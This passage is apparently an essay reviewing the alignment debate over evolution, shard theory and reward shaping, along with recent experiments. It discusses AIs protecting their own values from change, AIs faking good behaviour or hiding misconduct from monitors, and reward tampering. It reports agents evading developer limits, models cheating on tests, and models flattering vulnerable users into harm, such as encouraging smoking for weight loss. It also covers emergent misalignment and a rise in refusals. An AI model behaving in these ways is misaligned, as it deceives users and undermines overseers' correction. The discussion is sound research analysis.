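Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the leap in human abilities to culture, which lets people pass on some of what they learn, while most of what other animals learn dies with them. Pope supposes that a brain updates twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates for each step of evolution. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in culture, culture still moves about 100,000 times faster than genes. These figures are only illustrative, and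 they treat one brain update as equal to one step of evolution, which Pope thinks underrates the brain.

AI companies put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than training billions of learners and deleting each one before it can teach the next. Pope therefore sees no comparable amount of wasted learning for an AI to put to use. He still thinks AI could improve very fast if it took over AI research or gathered its own training data, but he expects these jumps to be smaller and easier to study in advance.

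Pope also denies that contraception shows values failing in a new environment. Such a failure would require a mind that learned its values in one environment and then moved to another. A woman who grew up with contraceptives and ice cream learned her values in a world that contained both, so Pope counts her and her distant ancestors as separate training runs. This is a good answer to the claim about new environments, but a weaker one to item 16 of the List, because people on the savannah did not pursue genetic fitness either. Pope attributes that to an odd arrangement in which evolution shapes a learner but provides no supervision during its lifetime.

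Pope concludes that forecasters should not cite evolution at all, even as an illustration. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because insane space clowns fitted them with landmines for hubcaps, a failure that teaches other manufacturers nothing. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out nearly every argument from past cases. Pope's conclusion also requires culture to fully explain the human leap. Young songbirds learn their songs from adults, and young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching their mothers, so culture of some kind existed long before people did, and something else must help explain why only humans made the leap.

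Byrnes addressed the same gap in a January 2025 review of the debate. He agreed that evolution is a poor model of AI development, but thought Soares's worry still held without the comparison. Pope credits human versatility to better and broader training data. Byrnes pointed out that people produced those data themselves, by working things out and building on the results, with no outside teacher to teach them algebra or metallurgy. An AI that learned in this way could go well beyond anything its developers had trained it on. The disagreement is then about whether developers could test such an AI safely while it was still weak, and ancient history offers little evidence about that.

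Cannell went further than Pope and argued in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that evolution had succeeded. Humans outnumber a typical species of great ape by more than ten thousand to one, which looks like success for a process that favours copying genes. A commenter answered that selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, whatever happens to the total. Suppose a gene gives its carriers slightly more offspring, but every copy of it slightly lowers the fertility of the whole species. It will spread until everyone has it, even if the species then dies out. So a large population does not show that people want what selection favoured. Cannell thought this was beside the point because humans would count as a success on any reasonable measure. But Yudkowsky and Soares are arguing about what people want, and the commenter has the stronger argument on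 that question.

### After *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares make the evolution argument in "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that the link between an AI's training and its eventual goals will be "complicated, unpredictable to engineers in advance, and possibly not predictable in principle". For example, nobody watching our ancestors could have foreseen sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no nourishment.

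The philosopher Will MacAskill thought evolution was a good way to show general readers that training does not automatically produce the intended result, but a bad guide to how hard alignment is. A defender of the book replied that MacAskill had misstated the chapter's argument. Mechanize, an AI start-up, complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers no theory that data could refute. That complaint is fair when applied to the analogy alone, because if an AI's goals could turn out to be almost anything, hardly any observation of its behaviour would count against the prediction.

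*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes replacing the book's comparison. Dog breeders chose which animals to keep and in what surroundings, as AI developers choose data and rewards. Most breeds now rarely attack people unprovoked, and the exceptions are mainly breeds that people selected for aggression. The essay also criticizes Turner's preferred comparison, because parents cannot choose what a child's brain finds rewarding, and brains sometimes reward cruelty and lying, whereas developers can reward whatever they like. But its author doubts that a superintelligent dog would be safe, since it might replace us with owners it liked better. Paul Christiano had raised selective breeding as an objection to Yudkowsky years earlier, and one reader complained that the book's chapter still did not answer it.

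*The evolution argument sucks* rejects the comparison because evolution selects genomes, while AI training produces something more like a finished brain. It argues that no genome could make every adult want one abstract thing regardless of upbringing, so evolution's failure to do this is little evidence about training a network directly. It also argues that experiments on real AI systems are now much stronger evidence than any analogy. One commenter there agreed, but thought that within-lifetime learning had always been the better comparison. Another defended the chapter's conclusion without the biology, arguing, much as item 21 of the List does, that low training error does not show what a system will do in new situations. That argument would hold even if Turner and Pope were right about what happens in a child's brain.

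## Whether the human case carries over to AI

Even if Turner and Pope are right about how a child comes to love a dog, an AI could turn out very differently. It starts without the drives a baby is born with, and it might become far more powerful than any person or learn to rewrite itself.

### Kindness between unequals

One commenter on the July essay, tailcalled, suspected that human kindness depends on people having roughly equal power. People need their neighbours, and their neighbours can retaliate, so behaving decently is usually in their own interest. An AI that could overpower everyone would have no such reason to be decent.

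The usual reply is that parents, pet owners and vegans care about beings that can't bargain with them or return the favour. Vegans, for example, give up food they may like for the sake of animals they will never meet. These cases show that some human kindness survives a huge gap in power, but they don't all support Turner and Pope equally. Natural selection strongly favours parents who look after their young, so parental love is the case most likely to depend on elaborate inborn machinery. Veganism is better evidence that ordinary learning can extend concern to the powerless. But most people eat meat, and an AI designer needs a process that works nearly every time.

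Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, doubts that good behaviour spreads by itself from situations where it benefits the agent to situations where it doesn't. If an agent gains by cooperating 95 percent of the time but has no inborn drives to fit in and to care about others, it could simply learn to tell when cooperating won't benefit it. Many people assume that it would also cooperate the other 5 percent of the time, and Byrnes thinks this is because nearly everyone they know has those drives.

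### The best of a thousand people

Pope's reply to the worry about power also relied on how much people differ. Some people treat the weak far better than average, and a designer who understood why could try to make an AI do the same. A calculation can only illustrate the size of these differences, because nobody has a reliable way to measure kindness.

Finding the kindest of 1,000 people takes about 10 bits of selection (log₂ 1,000). Each bit halves the group. If kindness follows a bell curve, that person will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. A man that far above the mean in height would be roughly 23 centimetres taller than average. Ten bits is not much selection, so the top of the human range may look easy to reach.

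The calculation shows that people vary, but not that anyone could build a mind kinder than the kindest person. The tallest of 1,000 men is no evidence that a man could be four metres tall. Selection also has diminishing returns. The best of a million people takes 20 bits to find but is only about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. The test would also cover only people with ordinary human power, and few of us would trust even the winner with unlimited power.

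A poor test makes the gain smaller still. If test scores have a correlation of *r* with real kindness, and both follow bell curves, choosing the top scorer out of 1,000 people gives an expected gain of 3.2 × *r* standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5, the gain is about 1.6 standard deviations, which a perfect test could achieve with a dozen people. The rest of the top scorer's score may come from charm or skill at faking. Byrnes mentions psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about others and only made them better at pretending.

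### Minds that can change themselves

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, argued that human values look stable mainly because people are limited. Nobody can yet redesign their own brain or become vastly more intelligent. If people could, Armstrong expected that little of what we now call our values would stay fixed.

Turner replied by imagining a range of pills that change a person's values. He asked whether someone who understood what each pill did would choose one that left them with almost none of their old values. A mother would refuse a pill that ended her love for her children, because she would judge the pill by the love she has now.

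Refusing the pill works well when the person can see what it will do. Gradual change is harder to guard against because each step may look acceptable. Byrnes expects future AI to keep learning as it works, finding new options and new ways to think about its surroundings, so an AI with good intentions today may effectively be a different AI in a few months.

Another commenter, sairjy, worried that a capable AI could tamper with any reward meant to make it care about people. This is called wireheading, which means seizing control of one's reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to encourage. Turner's general answer, as in his reply to the List, is that a learner need not adopt reward as its goal. He gives the example of wanting to spend time with friends. He could look for a way to trick his brain into registering as much friendship as possible, but he predicts that he would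 end up daydreaming alone, so his wish to see his friends counts against the plan.

People avoid heroin because they know what it would do to their other wants. An AI could avoid tampering with its reward function for a similar reason, but it would need the right values before its first chance to tamper. Byrnes points out that a continually learning agent's reward function can correct most kinds of mistake after the agent makes them. If the mistake permanently changes the reward function itself, the original function is no longer there to correct it.

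### Turner's diamond story

In late 2022 Turner described how someone might use fairly ordinary methods to train an AI to care about diamonds. He wanted an AI that would make a great many diamonds, whatever else it cared about. He did not try to solve the original diamond maximizer problem, because he thinks a pure maximizer is unnatural and extremely difficult to build. He even lets the AI kill everyone in his story, since he is only asking whether the designer can choose what the AI values.

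The network first learns to predict large amounts of data about the world, which should give it a concept of diamonds. It then controls a robot by copying people, some of whom are walking towards diamonds. The designer starts rewarding it for approaching a diamond only after these two stages. The designer also penalizes it for approaching a sapphire, five chairs, or a shiny white object that is not a diamond, so that only the concept of a diamond separates good choices from bad ones. The tasks become harder, from crossing a room to winning simulated chess games and solving mazes, and there is always a diamond at the end.

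Turner expects this training to build a strong diamond shard before the AI knows enough to fake the behavior that training rewards. Once the AI understands its training, he expects it to protect the shard, because a future version that cared less about diamonds would make fewer of them. The designer never has to define a diamond exactly, because the AI would care about typical diamonds, much as people care about friends without a definition of friendship.

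Soares, in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, expected the plan to fail earlier than that. Training that was only about diamonds would produce a stupid robot that heads for diamonds. Training hard enough to make it think would also reward other things, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently, and those could become goals too. The diamond goal itself might split into a liking for glittering things, or for being near diamonds. Nobody could then be confident which goals would survive once the AI examined itself and tried to resolve the conflicts among them. Soares compares this to someone who loves mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is stronger, but the person may side with the unease after thinking it over.

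Turner answered that the chess games and mazes do require thought, and that the AI could like glittering things as well as diamonds. He agreed that the diamond shard might not form properly, and called this a main way the story could go wrong. But if the shard is strong when the AI settles its conflicts, he saw reason to expect it to survive, because the AI would reject any plan that led to fewer diamonds. Turner said he was "proposing that we don't need" an impressive new technique.

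His reply about survival assumes that the diamond shard already has most of the influence, which Soares doubts. One commenter argued that the goals most closely tied to planning, such as a drive to do science or gain power, would have the advantage. The commenter often feels an urge to eat ice cream on seeing it, but would not keep that urge as a fundamental value after careful thought. An AI might likewise drop a love of diamonds, or of people.

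Another commenter suggested training a million AIs with slightly different built-in rewards and learning from the ones that seemed to care most about diamonds. That would be 20 bits of selection, but it would have the same problem as a kindness test. The commenter acknowledged that the AIs that looked best might just be better liars, so the researchers would need a reliable way to look inside them.

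Charlie Steiner, who also works on alignment, complained that the story left too many choices open. His post was first titled *Shard theory alignment requires magic*, where "magic" meant steps that nobody yet knows how to carry out. Turner objected that readers would think the title meant shard theory needed miracles, and the post is now called *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters*.

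To train an AI to be good rather than to like diamonds, a designer would have to decide which people it should help, over what period, and how to reward its choices in moral dilemmas. Tasks that are too hard can also teach the wrong lesson. Steiner imagines a chess beginner who repeatedly plays a very strong program and gets a reward for each piece captured. The beginner learns to grab pieces but still loses. An AI may also lock in crude values if it starts protecting them too early, or learn to exploit the reward first if it starts too late.

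Turner pointed out that he had listed many of these questions himself. But he thought value formation might be so robust that most reasonable choices would work, even if nobody could yet be sure. Steiner asked how anyone would find out. Turner agreed that high confidence would take more research, so Steiner's complaint still applies to anyone who has to decide whether a powerful system is safe to train.

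Another researcher called shard theory "not a theory, or even a hypothesis", saying it mostly restated the common assumption that neural networks are just sets of rules of thumb. The researcher also complained that its advocates ignored the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. Turner later replied that he had got stuck and burned out before he could take shard theory beyond the introductory material. He had also come to think that theoretical progress was less important, especially as he had not yet confirmed some of his basic suspicions about real systems by experiment.

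### What language models copy from people

Byrnes thinks language models behave acceptably mainly because they imitate people. If he is right, the fact that they are usually polite and helpful after being trained partly with reward does little to confirm that the human case carries over to AI. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge amount of human writing, a stage called pretraining. Its predictions directly become its behaviour, because it writes the word it predicts. A person who watches a skateboarder, by contrast, may learn to predict the next trick, but takes up skateboarding only if they want to, and may be put off if they despise the skateboarder.

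Byrnes gives partly invented figures for a model that has to write a difficult mathematical proof. The untrained network has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing it. The chance rises to 0.1 percent after pretraining, 1 percent after training on people's or AIs' ratings, and 30 percent after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining therefore provides about 156 bits, and all later training about 8. On these figures, reward mostly selects among things the model has already learned from people.

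If that is right, a polite chatbot is weak evidence for Turner and Pope's account, because it has copied the results of human value formation without going through a similar process. Byrnes also warns that imitation will matter less as developers use more reinforcement learning that rewards success by any means. AI agents have since evaded limits that their developers set, so his 2025 view that language models were basically fine now needs more qualification.

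Byrnes worries most about AI that would learn as a brain does, with no imitation stage. He gives the example of seeing a man called Ahmed in a queue for ice cream. Someone with no social drives learns that queueing gets you ice cream. Most people also feel something about Ahmed, perhaps pity because he looks sad, and that feeling can become a reason to act. Byrnes thinks the genome creates compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code in the brain's reward function. Nobody knows what those lines are, and AI reward functions lack them. He argues that rewarding an AI whenever it appears to behave well would not replace them, because an AI that avoids doing bad things would earn the same reward as one that only avoids getting caught.

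Byrnes agrees with Turner that researchers should study people, and makes human social drives a major part of his research. He is also more hopeful than Yudkowsky, partly because programmers will write an AI's reward function themselves, but he doubts that anyone now knows what that function should be.

### Experiments on reward

Researchers can already use language models to test a narrower claim, that designers can reliably shape an agent's final values by changing when it gets reward. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* lists this among nine theses that a LessWrong writer, LawrenceC, drew from shard theory.

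OpenAI researchers have produced some of the best evidence for that thesis. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, used a language model to write difficult conversations in 12 fields, including health, law and business. In each conversation, the model being trained earned reward for showing one of 15 traits, such as honesty or openness to correction. These conversations made up 5 percent of its reinforcement learning. A comparison model received only ordinary training, with the same amount of computing power. The first model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of conduct and benefit to users, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points, and significantly worse on three.

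In a stricter version, the researchers rewarded the traits only in conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On programming tasks that it could not complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6 to 40 percent. The gains depended on the reward and not on the conversations alone. When the researchers kept the original mixed conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas rewarding the traits had significantly improved seven.

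Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. The trained model refused 23.9 percent of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2 percent for the comparison model, and in everyday conversations refusals rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

This result favours Turner and Pope, since a small amount of reward changed the model's behaviour widely and in the direction its designers chose. But the reward was far from crude, because every conversation had its own written criteria for a good answer. The model had also read a great deal about honesty before anyone rewarded it for honesty, so Byrnes could explain the result as reward strengthening a pattern that came from people. And the tests measured behaviour, which could improve without the model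 caring about anything new.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, provide evidence for the critics. They rewarded 11 fairly small language models for getting the approval of simulated users. Half of the users were easy to exploit, for example because they wanted someone to endorse a bad idea. One of these users was a 23-year-old aspiring fashion model who asked about smoking to stay thin. One of the trained language models called the idea smart and told her to go for it, but it gave a cautious new parent sensible advice about stress.

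The effect of model size depended on the setting. When the AI acted as a kind of therapist, larger models exploited susceptible users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. When it gave general advice or discussed politics, larger models exploited them more, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. Eshuijs and colleagues measured behaviour only in the settings where they trained the models, so they did not test whether the bad behaviour spread to other settings. Still, similar rewards for approval had very different effects depending on details of the set-up, as Steiner had warned.

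Training can spread bad behaviour as well as good. In earlier experiments, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies, such as mixing in harmless training data, can make a model look safe in ordinary tests, but the bad behaviour returns when a question contains cues from the harmful training. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that harmful training affects a model's answers most when the question is close to the training data in the model's internal representation. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average correlation between this distance and harm was −0.73.

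These two results come from training on examples rather than from reward, but they fit shard theory's picture, in which particular situations trigger many different influences on behavior. That is not very reassuring for a designer, because a model could pass every ordinary test and still behave badly when a user's request resembles the part of its training that led to the bad behavior.
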